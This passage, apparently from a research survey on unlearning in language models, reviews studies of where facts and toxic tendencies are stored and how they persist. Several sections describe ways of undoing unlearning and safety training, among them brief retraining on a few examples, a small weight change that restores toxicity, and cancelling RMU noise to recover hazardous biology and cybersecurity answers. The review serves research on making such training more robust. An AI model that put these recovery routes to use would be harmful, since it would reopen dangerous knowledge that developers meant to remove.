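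To test relearning, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the old answers came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. But editing the whole model, all MLP layers or even random components was competitive with editing the lookup layers. This result is therefore better evidence against using causal tracing to choose where to edit than for choosing the lookup layers. The other tasks don't distinguish the methods, because retraining brought back everything when the forget set was a whole sport and at most 7% of the answers on CounterFact, whichever weights the researchers had edited.

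Probe results support the idea that lookup edits have a deeper effect inside the model. A probe of the early layers could still read almost every athlete's true sport after edits guided by tracing, and it could read the fewest after lookup edits. In Gemma-2-9B, however, training the whole model or random MLP layers reduced the probe's success almost as much as lookup edits did.

The proposed explanation fits attribution patching better than causal tracing. For one set of CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected 60% of the weights in the MLP layers used for extraction and 9% of those in the lookup layers. Causal tracing selected 30% and 36%, so missing the lookup layers can't fully explain its failure there. Training on extraction and lookup together may let the model change mostly extraction because that is easier, but the evidence for this is thin. When the researchers allowed about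 six million weights to be switched off, causal tracing removed 0.15% of the extraction MLP weights and a similar share of the lookup weights, 0.13%.

### Planting personal data in known weights

Nobody knows which weights hold a real person's address in an ordinary model, so nobody can check directly whether unlearning changed the right ones. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models in which they knew which weights held the information. They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with profiles of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights. Training text about a person changed only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight.

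Three groups made up the forget set and three the retain set. The experiment tested how well unlearning removed email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. Each weight received a score based on how unlearning had changed it, and aim was the chance that a random weight in the forget groups' share of the weights scored higher than a random one outside it. A value of 1 means perfect aim, and 0.5 means the changes were unrelated to where the data was stored.

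They tried three existing methods. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that trains the whole model, AlphaEdit descends from ROME and MEMIT, and MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts to train. They also built OracleGrad, which knows the right weights and changes only those. Its objective is simple: gradient ascent on the forget set plus ordinary training on the retain set. In the results for email addresses, recall is the share of an address's tokens that the model still gets right:

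| Method | Aim, 1B model | Forget-set recall, 1B | Forget-set recall, 7B | Change in MMLU, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 37.1% | +0.2 points |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 1.6% | −1.5 points |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 9.8% | −28.8 points |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 1.6% | −1.5 points |

For every kind of data in both models, the existing methods were no better, or barely better, than chance at targeting the right part of the model. They still changed the output, and in the 7B model MemFlex reduced recall to exactly the same level as OracleGrad. But MemFlex also lowered the probability of the data to keep to practically zero, compared with 99.9% for OracleGrad. The data to keep was always of a different kind from the data to forget.

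To see what information remained, Boglioni and colleagues briefly trained the unlearned models to answer questions about other people, then asked 200 times about each of 100 people the models were supposed to have forgotten. Models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex revealed many of the email addresses, those unlearned with SimNPO revealed fewer, and those unlearned with OracleGrad revealed the fewest. This fits the idea that unlearning removes a fact if it trains the right weights and only hides it otherwise. But SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad for phone and licence numbers, and the 7B model unlearned with MemFlex leaked no phone numbers. SimNPO had also damaged the 7B model badly, so that model may have leaked less because of the damage rather than because the facts were removed.

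Editing the right weights may not explain all of OracleGrad's success, because OracleGrad also differs from the other methods in its objective. A fairer comparison would run the same objective on an equally large set of random weights, as Lee, Hwang and colleagues did. OracleGrad also benefits from how the researchers built the models, with information about the people to remember and the people to forget in separate weights. It therefore could not overwrite what the models had stored about the people to remember.

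Nothing in normal training makes a model store information about different people in separate weights like this. Many email addresses combine a first name and a surname, so weights that help to produce one address probably help with others. The researchers also scattered each group's weights at random through attention and MLP layers, whereas natural factual recall seems to depend heavily on certain MLP layers. The restricted models memorised fewer people than models trained freely, and too few to be useful when limited to 1% or 2% of the weights. Choosing whole neurons and attention heads instead of scattered weights made little difference to how much the models memorised.

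The experiment therefore shows that editing the right weights can help when a memory is stored separately. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories in such compact places. They suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data confine it to chosen weights from the start. That would help with future models, but it would not help the woman whose address is already stored in an existing model.

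### Locations that move

Even an accurate map describes the model before unlearning, and unlearning changes the model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed circuits, the sets of connected components that a task depends on, while they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each connection they measured the effect $I$ of disrupting it on the output. They then added up the changes:

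$$\text{distance} = \sum_{(i,j)} \left| I_{\text{before}}(i \to j) - I_{\text{after}}(i \to j) \right|$$

A large distance means the task now depends on different connections. Circuits changed even for tasks the model could already do well, and attention components changed much more than MLP components. The researchers associate attention with skills, such as copying a repeated pattern, and MLP layers with knowledge.

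They then fine-tuned only the 800 components in a task's original circuit. This worked better than fine-tuning the whole model, but about as well as fine-tuning 800 random components, so training fewer weights helped regardless of which ones were chosen. When the researchers instead used the circuit found after a full round of fine-tuning, the chosen components did beat random ones on arithmetic. This isn't yet a practical method, because the model has to be fine-tuned once before that circuit can be found.

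They suspected that localization looks useful in unlearning because most unlearning experiments remove knowledge, which moves less. To test this, they separately unlearned the biology questions in WMDP and induction, which is the skill of predicting B after A when B followed A earlier in the text. The table gives the error rate on the target and the accuracy on unrelated questions.

| Target | Weights trained | Error on target | Accuracy kept elsewhere |
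|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology | Whole model | 68.5% | 46.7% |
| Dangerous biology | Random components | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| Dangerous biology | Original circuit | 73.6% | 45.7% |
| Induction | Whole model | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Induction | Random components | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Induction | Original circuit | 95.5% | 36.7% |

The original circuit beats random components by about two points on each measure for biology, and by less than one point for induction. This is the predicted pattern, but both advantages are small, and so is the difference between them. Induction is also an ability rather than a disposition to produce a kind of text. If toxic words come largely from late MLP layers, as in GPT2-medium, the same reasoning would predict that toxicity, like knowledge, stays in the same place.

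Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, are more optimistic. Their method, LOCUS, chooses directions as well as locations. It pairs each hazardous question $x_h$ with a harmless one $x_b$ on the same topic and patches activations both ways at each module $l$:

$$C_l = \mathbb{E}\left[s(x_h) - s(x_h;\, h_l^h \leftarrow h_l^b)\right] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[s(x_b;\, h_l^b \leftarrow h_l^h) - s(x_b)\right]$$

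Here $s$ is the margin by which the model prefers the correct answer, and the arrow means replacing one activation with the other. The first term tests whether the module is necessary, the second tests whether it is sufficient, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. LOCUS keeps the modules with high scores and selects the most relevant weights within them.

It then finds the main directions in which the modules' inputs differ between hazardous and harmless questions. It takes out whatever these share with the main directions of ordinary text, and reduces each module's response to what is left:

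$$W' = W(I - \lambda QQ^T)$$

The columns of $Q$ are the remaining directions and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Because the projection is on the right of $W$, the module loses sensitivity to a direction in its input. Projecting out toxicity on the left, as in $(I - tt^T)W$, instead removes a direction from the output. Finally, LOCUS trains the selected weights to forget, leaving out the parts of each update that would most affect ordinary performance.

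In Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on WMDP fell from 62.1% to 38.9%, and the model kept 95.8% of its general performance. Gradient ascent on the whole model lowered accuracy to 39.8% but kept only 87.4% of general performance. In three models, the top fifth of modules accounted for 47% to 58% of the total causal effect. Training 1% of the weights lowered accuracy to 41.2%. Training 5% lowered it by another 2.4 points but reduced general performance from 96.1% to 91.8%.

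Choosing good directions explains only a little of the advantage. At about 43% accuracy on WMDP, avoiding the directions that matter for ordinary text raised retained general performance from 94.8% to 95.7%. The rest of the advantage may come from choosing the right modules or just from training fewer weights, as in the fine-tuning experiments of Chen and colleagues. Training a random 1% of the weights would show which explanation is right.

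LOCUS also selects modules by their effect on the output, which should favour extraction over lookup if Guo and colleagues are right. Its recovery results are compatible with that, since accuracy returned more slowly than after the other methods but still rose substantially with retraining. Das and Roy claim only greater resistance to retraining, not deletion. The harmless questions cover the same topic as the dangerous ones but differ in intent, so some of what LOCUS removes may be the model's recognition of a dangerous question rather than the biology needed to answer it.

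### What a test for tendencies would need

Nearly all of this evidence concerns facts. For toxicity, there is little beyond an experiment by Das and colleagues, in which editing random layers reduced toxic output more than editing the layers identified by tracing, partly because the random edits damaged the model's writing. There are therefore almost no direct tests of the idea that tendencies should be edited in different places from facts because their mechanisms differ.

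A version of *LACUNA* for rudeness could test whether knowing where a tendency is stored tells you where to edit. Researchers would train a model on insulting text while allowing only a chosen set of weights to change, then run the same unlearning objective on those weights and, for comparison, on random ones. They would need training insults on many subjects, and would have to test the model on subjects that never appeared with insults in training. Otherwise the model might only have memorized rude phrases, and the researchers could mistake that for a tendency.

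The tendency would be hard to confine to one part of the model. You can find every text about an invented person by searching for the name, but no search finds every insult. Any insults a filter missed would train the rest of the model to be rude. The researchers also couldn't start from an existing model, because it would already have learned to be rude from its pretraining data. They would have to train a small model from scratch on carefully filtered text, or plant an invented mannerism that no model has. The mannerism would be easier to control but might lack toxicity's connections with anger, slang and other things people express by swearing.

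Starting from an existing model would also cause another problem. An invented address is new information, so the weights that change during training have to supply it. A model that already knows thousands of insults needs only a small change to start using them. The chosen weights might then hold only the tendency to use insults, while the insults themselves stayed in other weights. Resetting the chosen weights would make the model polite, but it would still know the insults. To detect this, the researchers could reset those weights to their earlier values and then retrain the model on a few insults. If it became rude much faster than a model that had never learned any insults, the chosen weights would have held only the tendency to use them.

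Researchers would also want several versions of the model, with the tendency to be rude confined to early layers, to late layers or to weights scattered throughout, since studies of toxicity disagree about which layers matter. They could compare this tendency directly with factual recall by planting invented addresses in the same models, in sets of weights of the same size. If training the weights where the target was planted worked better than training random ones for addresses but not for rudeness, knowing where something is stored would be useful for editing facts but not tendencies.

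## What remains in the weights after the output has changed

A company might train its chatbot until it no longer insults people or gives out the woman's address, and still release a model whose weights contain both the tendency to insult and the address. Researchers check for this by comparing the model's weights and activations before and after training, and by testing how easily the old output comes back. If facts and tendencies need different unlearning methods, the same training might erase one and only suppress the other.

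### Toxicity after DPO

After finding the toxic value vectors in GPT2-medium, Lee and colleagues trained the model with DPO. To make the training pairs, they had it continue Wikipedia sentences twice, once normally and once while they used their toxicity probe to steer it towards abuse. After training on about 6,000 pairs, the model's toxicity score on their 1,199 prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while its perplexity rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

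The weights had hardly changed. Every part of the model, including the toxic value vectors and their keys, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The vectors that promote swear words were still there, but their neurons had become less active.

A neuron can go quiet without any change to its own weights. If training elsewhere in the model adds an offset $\delta$ to the stream $x$ before it reaches the neuron, the dot product with the neuron's key becomes

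$$k_i \cdot (x + \delta) = k_i \cdot x + k_i \cdot \delta$$

A neuron that fires strongly when its input is 2 will barely respond if an offset in the residual stream adds −3 to that input. Lee and colleagues found an offset like this at layer 19, which contains one of the most toxic vectors. Across prompts, DPO had moved the stream in much the same direction, away from the region where that vector's neuron fires.

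The offset came from tiny changes to value vectors in the earlier layers. Most of these vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the offset, but they still produced it because inactive neurons in GPT-2 have small negative activations, which reverse the sign of what each vector adds. Suppose 10,000 value vectors each change by −0.001 along the offset's direction, and each neuron has an activation of −0.1. Each change adds 0.0001 to the offset, and together they add 1. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO makes many tiny changes because its loss discourages drift from the frozen copy of the model.

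A small change to the weights of the DPO model brought its toxicity score back to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, without raising perplexity. DPO had therefore left the model fully able to produce toxic text. This doesn't prove that DPO worked by silencing the toxic vectors, because the weight change could have raised the score through different neurons from the ones DPO used to lower it.

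Yang and colleagues tested in four models whether DPO works by silencing toxic neurons. They ran each original model with selected neurons set to their average activations after DPO. If the explanation is right, changing only the toxic neurons should lower toxicity about as much as DPO does.

| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | Only the 256 most toxic neurons changed | Four groups of neurons changed |
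|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT2-medium, but only 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. The rest comes from slight shifts in neurons throughout the model. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that became less toxic into four groups, by the direction of the value vector and the sign of the activation:

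| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | What DPO does to the activation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Lowers it | The neuron adds less toxicity |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Lowers it further | The neuron removes more toxicity |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Raises it | The neuron removes more toxicity |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Raises it towards zero | The neuron adds less toxicity |

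Lee and colleagues considered only the first group. In Llama the four groups are about the same size, but in GPT2-medium, 90% of these neurons have negative activations. Changing all four groups lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT2-medium and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. This change can lower toxicity more than DPO because DPO also makes nearly half of all neurons push more towards toxicity, and the experiment did not change those neurons.

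The four groups follow largely from how they are defined. A neuron's value vector points either toward or away from toxicity, and its activation is either positive or negative, so any neuron that became less toxic has to belong to one of the four. Yang and colleagues also selected the neurons for having become less toxic, so it is unsurprising that together they reduce toxicity.

A second experiment avoids this problem because it uses nothing from the DPO model. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, lowering those whose value vectors point towards toxicity and raising those whose vectors point away from it. Toxicity fell at least as far as it had after DPO in all four models, although the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the real text less well. Many tiny changes are therefore enough to make a model much less toxic. The researchers infer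 that small disruptions almost anywhere in the model could bring the toxicity back.

### Facts after fine-tuning

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked for similar traces after unlearning facts. They made LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B-Instruct forget ten well-known concepts each. One of their methods was DPO, and the other combined gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on a retain set. They then restored one ingredient of the original model at a time, in five consecutive layers, and measured

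$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{restored}}}{E_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

where $E$ is the average squared difference from the original model's token scores. A recovery of 1 means that the model's output is back to normal, and 0 means that restoring the ingredient made no difference.

Restoring the value vectors gave a recovery below 0.001, whichever layers the researchers chose. Restoring attention outputs in the middle and later layers gave a recovery between 0.3 and a little over 0.4, and restoring the activations of MLP neurons in just the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more. Restoring both activations and attention outputs raised the peak above 0.9. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning changes how the model retrieves its knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the value vectors.

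The high numbers are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the restored activations come from the original model. Copying them into the last few layers could bring back the answer even if the unlearned model had lost the fact completely.

Restoring the value vectors doesn't have this problem, because it puts back only weights. But a window of five layers could miss a change that extends over all 32. Lee and colleagues traced DPO's effect on toxicity to tiny changes in the value vectors of many layers, so restoring only five of those layers might not have had much effect either.

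Even with that reservation, DPO seems to do much the same thing in both cases. It makes small changes across the model, and the model stops using the stored content even though most of it remains in the weights.

RMU leaves a different trace. In a public 7-billion-parameter RMU model, researchers found that dangerous questions produced unusually large activations at layer 8, where RMU had pushed them towards a random vector. From that layer on, the activations differed sharply from the original model's.

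When the researchers cancelled the noise that the random vector had added, the model mostly wrote sensible sentences again. Its WMDP scores regained about 71% of what they had lost in biology and 45% in cybersecurity, so much of the forgetting was shallow. The rest may go deeper, because training may have turned neurons that used to help with the answers into sources of noise, but a preliminary check was inconclusive. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) develops variants of RMU that replace the random direction with a meaningful one, and acknowledges that they too may be "superficial masking".

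### Information that never reaches the output

A model can hold an answer in its residual stream without any sign of it in the next-token probabilities. The score of each token $w$ is $e_w \cdot h$. Suppose the stream records the woman's address along a direction $v$, and $e_w \cdot v$ equals the same number $c$ for every token. Moving the stream by $a$ along $v$ then adds $ac$ to every score, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

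Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, turned this into a theorem. It uses mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $B$ tells you about $A$. Let $S$ be the answer, $C$ the text so far, $R$ the stream after the last layer and $Z$ the next token. Under some assumptions about noise,

$$I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S), \qquad I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

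Here $\mu_S$ is the average position of the stream along $v$ when the answer is $S$, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise around it. $N$ measures how spread out the positions for different answers are, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much $e_w \cdot v$ differs between tokens. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the output contains no information about the answer, however much the stream contains.

The theorem proves only that this can happen. To find out whether it does, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate output matrix for each layer of several unlearned models, using 80% of the forget set, and tested the matrices on the other 20%. The matrices could often produce answers that the models no longer gave. One question was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. A model unlearned with NPO, the variant of DPO that keeps only the rejected texts, answered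 2004, but the matrix for layer 28 gave the correct answer, 2005.

An earlier test of RMU found little with linear probes, which were used only to choose between multiple-choice answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered a good deal more with matrices that could generate text. To interpret their scores properly, you'd want the same test on a model that had never learned the facts, since some answers are easy to guess.

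They then trained models to defeat this kind of probe. On news articles, the original model's continuations had an overlap score of 56.3 with the real text. After NPO the score was 0.3, but brief retraining on a small part of the forget set raised it to 41.5. With the new method, retraining raised the score from 0.9 to 26.8, so recovery was harder but still possible. On questions about invented authors, the new method did no better than NPO after retraining.

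*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes a similar effect in a small, much simpler network, where a ReLU output stays at zero while the underlying score still distinguishes the suppressed feature. The paper doesn't claim that language models behave the same way, but the toxic neurons in GPT2-medium are a similar case, because DPO left them in place and made them less active.

### Retraining on other facts

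Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition of erasure for a fact. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it had been 1949 and that the model had learned that year instead. If unlearning had truly removed the fact, nobody could tell from the weights which of the two years the model had learned:

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

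where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ is the trained weights and $U$ is the unlearning method.

Researchers can't calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger used a relearning test. They made Llama 3 8B forget a set of facts, retrained it on some of them and tested it on the others. The facts are unrelated to each other, so retraining on some can't teach the model the others.

"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" tested gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The facts to be unlearned, all from pretraining, included the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions on general subjects and a cleaned-up version of WMDP. After unlearning, each model was retrained on some of these facts and tested on the others. In every case, it reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.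 With RMU, retraining recovered the years of events even when unlearning had been strong enough to cut accuracy on retained material to 25%.

To check that the test could detect facts they knew were present, Deeb and Roger built a model that stored invented birthdays in the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

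Birthdays that the model had learned through ordinary fine-tuning were harder to recover. The recovery rate was below 35% after gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, but still high after RMU. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so most of the recovery below 35% may have been guessing. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning adds facts superficially, which makes them easy to remove. Many unlearning tests use invented facts of this kind, so they could make methods look better than they are. The woman's address, if the model learned it in pretraining, is probably more like the years of events.

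Knowing the year of one event doesn't help you work out the year of another. If retraining on some years restores the rest, unlearning probably gave the model something that affected all of them, such as a habit of getting questions of this kind wrong, rather than blocking each fact separately. Training meant to remove facts can therefore leave them in place and add a tendency not to state them.

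As Deeb and Roger point out, a method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might pass their test without erasing any facts.

### The wording that brings a fact back

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) suggest what the habit might be. They made Llama-2-7B-chat forget ten of the 200 invented authors in the TOFU benchmark, concentrating on questions that asked for an author's full name. They then retrained the model on one of two harmless sets. The first contained different questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. The second contained questions asking for other authors' full names, in nearly the same words as the forgotten questions.

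Contrary to what you might expect, questions about the forgotten authors brought back less of what the model had unlearned than questions about other authors did. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about the forgotten authors brought back none of the names, while questions about other authors brought names back after a few updates. The same happened after unlearning with NPO and with a third method, and with trivia about Harry Potter that the model had learned in pretraining. In the Harry Potter case, questions about Frodo and Sherlock Holmes revived more than an account of Harry's life that contained several of the answers.

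A typical answer begins "The full name of the fictitious author born in" and ends with the name. The opening words are much the same in every answer, so unlearning suppresses them more than the names. When the researchers supplied the opening words, the unlearned model still added the right name about 90% of the time. Retraining on similar sentences brings the names back because it makes the opening words likely again.

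These results also cast doubt on an earlier benchmark's conclusion that forgotten material returns when the retraining text is about the same subject. The benchmark's retraining sets differed in size, so some models received more retraining than others. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues retrained on every set for the same number of steps and took the best result, the differences mostly disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored the forgotten material about as well as text on the subject.

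If the habit depends on wording, varying the wording in the forget set should make unlearning more thorough. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the forgotten questions in many ways. After 50 steps of unlearning on these versions, retraining brought back no names, and the model no longer completed the answer when given its opening words. This suggests that a company trying to remove the woman's address should train against many ways of asking where she lives.

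The choice of method mattered too. Yoon, Hong and colleagues compared gradient ascent and NPO with DPO and with training the model to say that it didn't know. DPO and the "don't know" training suppressed the names sooner, but a few steps of retraining brought them back almost completely. The names were harder to recover after gradient ascent and NPO, though some still returned. The facts and the model were the same each time, so the difference must come from the training.

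### How often forgetting lasts

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) classify unlearning outcomes by whether the forgotten material returns after brief retraining and whether the model also loses what it should have kept. The ideal is lasting forgetting with no other loss. They tested Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, on 100 successive requests to forget groups of scientific abstracts and computer code. Before unlearning, its accuracy was 78.9% on the material to be forgotten and 65.5% on the material to be kept.

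| Unlearning method | Forget set, after unlearning | Forget set, after retraining | Retain set, after unlearning | Retain set, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, small steps | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| Gradient ascent, steps ten times larger | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Gradient ascent on selected weights | 27.8% | 31.5% | 51.4% | 53.5% |

The model in the first row seems to have forgotten nearly everything, but almost none of that loss is permanent. The loss in the second row is permanent because the model is ruined. After single unlearning requests, the damage was milder and performance usually recovered.

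The third row, from a run with 50 requests and a retain loss, is the closest to the ideal. Xu and colleagues call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible". The qualifier matters because they retrained this model only on unrelated data, whereas they retrained the other two on the forget set. In their main experiments, as little as a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. The model also lost 14 points on the retain set, which is a large loss for a company that only wanted to remove an address.

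Newer methods have raised the cost of recovery more than they have prevented it:

- *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that most methods change the dominant directions in a model's activations, which retraining easily reverses, and that changes along minor directions last longer.
- *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) introduces a method that resists retraining better than gradient ascent, NPO or teaching the model to say that it doesn't know, but not as well as a model trained from scratch without the data.
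- *BLADE* (2026) finds that both its own method and a recent rival lose ground under retraining.
- *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) finds that RMU models regain 27 percentage points of accuracy on dangerous questions, and that some models only seem resistant because unlearning has broken them.

Current methods often only suppress facts, and DPO only suppresses toxicity. This weakens the case for dividing methods by whether they target facts or tendencies, because facts return as well as tendencies. How fast facts return depends heavily on the method. For a company trying to remove the woman's address, the choice between DPO and gradient ascent may therefore matter more than whether it handles the address separately from the insults.

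The evidence on facts and the evidence on toxicity aren't quite comparable, though. Lee et al. and Yang et al. studied toxicity mainly by examining and changing the model's internals, whereas most of the work on facts relies on retraining. A fair comparison would use the same method to train one copy of a model to stop giving addresses and another to stop insulting people, then apply the same amount of retraining to each.

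### What erasure would mean for a tendency

Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because Deeb and Roger's definition of erasure doesn't carry over easily to tendencies. A fact could have had a different answer, such as 1949 instead of 1948. The nearest equivalent for insults is to let $Y$ record whether the model's training data contained insulting text. Erasure would then mean that nobody could tell from the weights whether the model had ever been insulting.

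Their retraining test carries over to tendencies even less well. It works for facts because learning one fact doesn't teach a model the others, but learning to insult footballers may well teach it to insult politicians. Deeb and Roger give a similar warning about capabilities such as coding, where it's hard to find two sets of examples such that learning one doesn't help with the other. If an unlearned model becomes rude after retraining on a few insults, the rudeness may have been in the weights all along, or the model may have learned it from the new examples.

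Lee and colleagues cite reports that as few as 100 fine-tuning examples can undo a model's safety training. That number means little unless we also know how many examples it takes to produce the same tendency in a model that never had it. If that model needs 5,000, the unlearned model clearly still had some of the tendency. If it needs 110, unlearning had erased nearly all of the tendency, but anyone with 100 examples could still restore it.

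It would be difficult to find a model that has never seen rude text, since even the clean web text that Li and colleagues used for their Olmo-1B models must include some rude comments. A planted mannerism would be easier to study. Suppose researchers teach a model to greet people in each profession with a made-up nickname, such as "flonk" for bakers, and then try to make it forget the nicknames. If retraining on half of the professions brings back the right nicknames for the other half, those nicknames were still in the weights, because they can't be worked out from the ones used in retraining.

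But the nicknames are facts, one for each profession. The tendency is the habit of using nicknames at all. A model that never had this habit would also learn it from the retraining examples, so the researchers would still have to compare how quickly the two models learned it to find out whether the habit had survived.

Erasing rudeness completely may not be desirable, because a model that screens forum posts has to recognize slurs. A model that can recognize them probably needs very little training to start using them, so a company that wants to keep it polite would do better to find out how many examples, or how much computing time, would make it rude again.

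## Shared representations and damage to what should be kept

Training a model to forget the woman's address can make it worse at recalling other people's addresses, or at writing English. A retain loss repairs some of this damage as training goes on. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* (2025), a progress report on eight months of small experiments, recommends avoiding the damage instead, because repairing finely tuned weights takes a lot of computing and is never complete. Avoiding it requires knowing how a change aimed at one fact affects others.

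### Why forgetting Paris affects Madrid

Training on a text changes each weight matrix in an MLP layer in proportion to

$$\Delta W = \sum_t g_t\, a_t^T$$

where $a_t$ is the vector of activations that enters the matrix at token $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient at the matrix's output, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change there. In "The capital of France is", the activations at "is" depend on the language, the grammar and the word "capital" as well as on France. A sentence about Spain has everything but the country in common with it.

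If you take one token from each of two texts, the similarity of their updates is a product:

$$\cos(\Delta W, \Delta W') = \cos(g, g')\,\cos(a, a')$$

Suppose the activations are $(3, 1, 0)$ for France and $(3, 0, 1)$ for Spain, where the first number represents what the two sentences share. Their cosine similarity is 0.9. If the gradients are equally similar, the updates have a similarity of 0.81, although the facts have nothing in common.

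Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, measured this similarity in Llama-3.2-1B. They compared the update for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" with the updates for other sentences:

| Sentence | Similarity to the Paris update |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 84% |
| The Paris sentence in German | 54% |
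| The Paris sentence in Spanish | 48% |
| The Paris sentence in Russian | 16% |
| The Paris sentence in Portuguese | 4% |
| What salt, diamond and other substances contain | 7–10% |
| The library is quiet | −1% |

They describe the first result as unlearning Madrid 84% as strongly as Paris. That is an estimate from the gradients, since they did not unlearn Paris and then test Madrid. A small step along the Paris update raises the loss on Madrid, relative to the loss on Paris, by

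$$\frac{\Delta W_P \cdot \Delta W_M}{\|\Delta W_P\|^2} = \cos(\Delta W_P, \Delta W_M)\,\frac{\|\Delta W_M\|}{\|\Delta W_P\|}$$

so the figure is exactly 84% only if the two updates have the same length.

The update depends more on the wording than on the fact. It overlaps heavily with the update for a different fact in the same English words, and hardly at all with the update for the same fact in Portuguese. Unlearning the woman's address in English could therefore damage the model's recall of her neighbours' addresses more than its recall of her own address in Portuguese. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* gives a similar figure, about 75%, for the capital of Italy, and suggests that the model mostly forgets how to understand the word "capital" in this context.

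This would also explain why retraining on some facts can bring back others. Training on Madrid and Rome would repair the model's handling of "the capital of", which would bring back Paris too.

### Removing what is common

One way to limit the damage is to block changes to some weights. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* does this with disruption masking, which changes a weight only if its gradients for forgetting and for retaining have the same sign. Sondej and Yang found that choosing weights one by one leaves too much damage. They used the Rome sentence to decide which parts of the Paris update to discard, then compared the remaining damage to the Madrid fact with the wanted effect on "France's capital is Paris". Discarding whole rows and columns instead of single weights lowered the ratio of damage to wanted effect from 33% to 5%.

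A column of the update corresponds to one element of the activations, and a row to one element of the gradients. But a single element can help to represent several things at once, so their method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations or CIR, removes directions instead:

1. Run the forget set through the model and save the activations entering each MLP layer and the gradients arriving at its output.
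2. Compute the average of the saved activations, and use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the 24 directions along which they vary most. Do the same for the gradients, with 36 directions.
3. Run the forget set again, removing the average and these directions from every activation and gradient.
4. Multiply the cleaned vectors together to get the update, and apply it.
5. Find the common directions again after each pass through the forget set, because they drift as the model changes.

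For activations, the removal is

$$a' = a - (a \cdot \hat{m})\,\hat{m}, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{24} (a' \cdot p_i)\,p_i$$

where $\hat{m}$ is the average scaled to length one and the $p_i$ are the principal components. In the example with France and Spain, removing the first coordinate leaves $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, and the overlap between the updates disappears. The exact number of directions matters little, since results were about the same anywhere from 12 to 48.

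CIR works with any forget loss. Sondej and Yang first tried lowering the score of the right answer, which stopped the model from recalling it but not from recognising it in a multiple-choice question. They got better results by training the MLP outputs away from their original values, with the loss

$$\frac{\text{ReLU}(o \cdot o_{\text{orig}})}{\text{average of } \|o_{\text{orig}}\|^2}$$

where $o$ is the layer's current output and $o_{\text{orig}}$ is what the original model would have produced. The loss reaches zero when the two are perpendicular.

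### How well it works on dangerous knowledge

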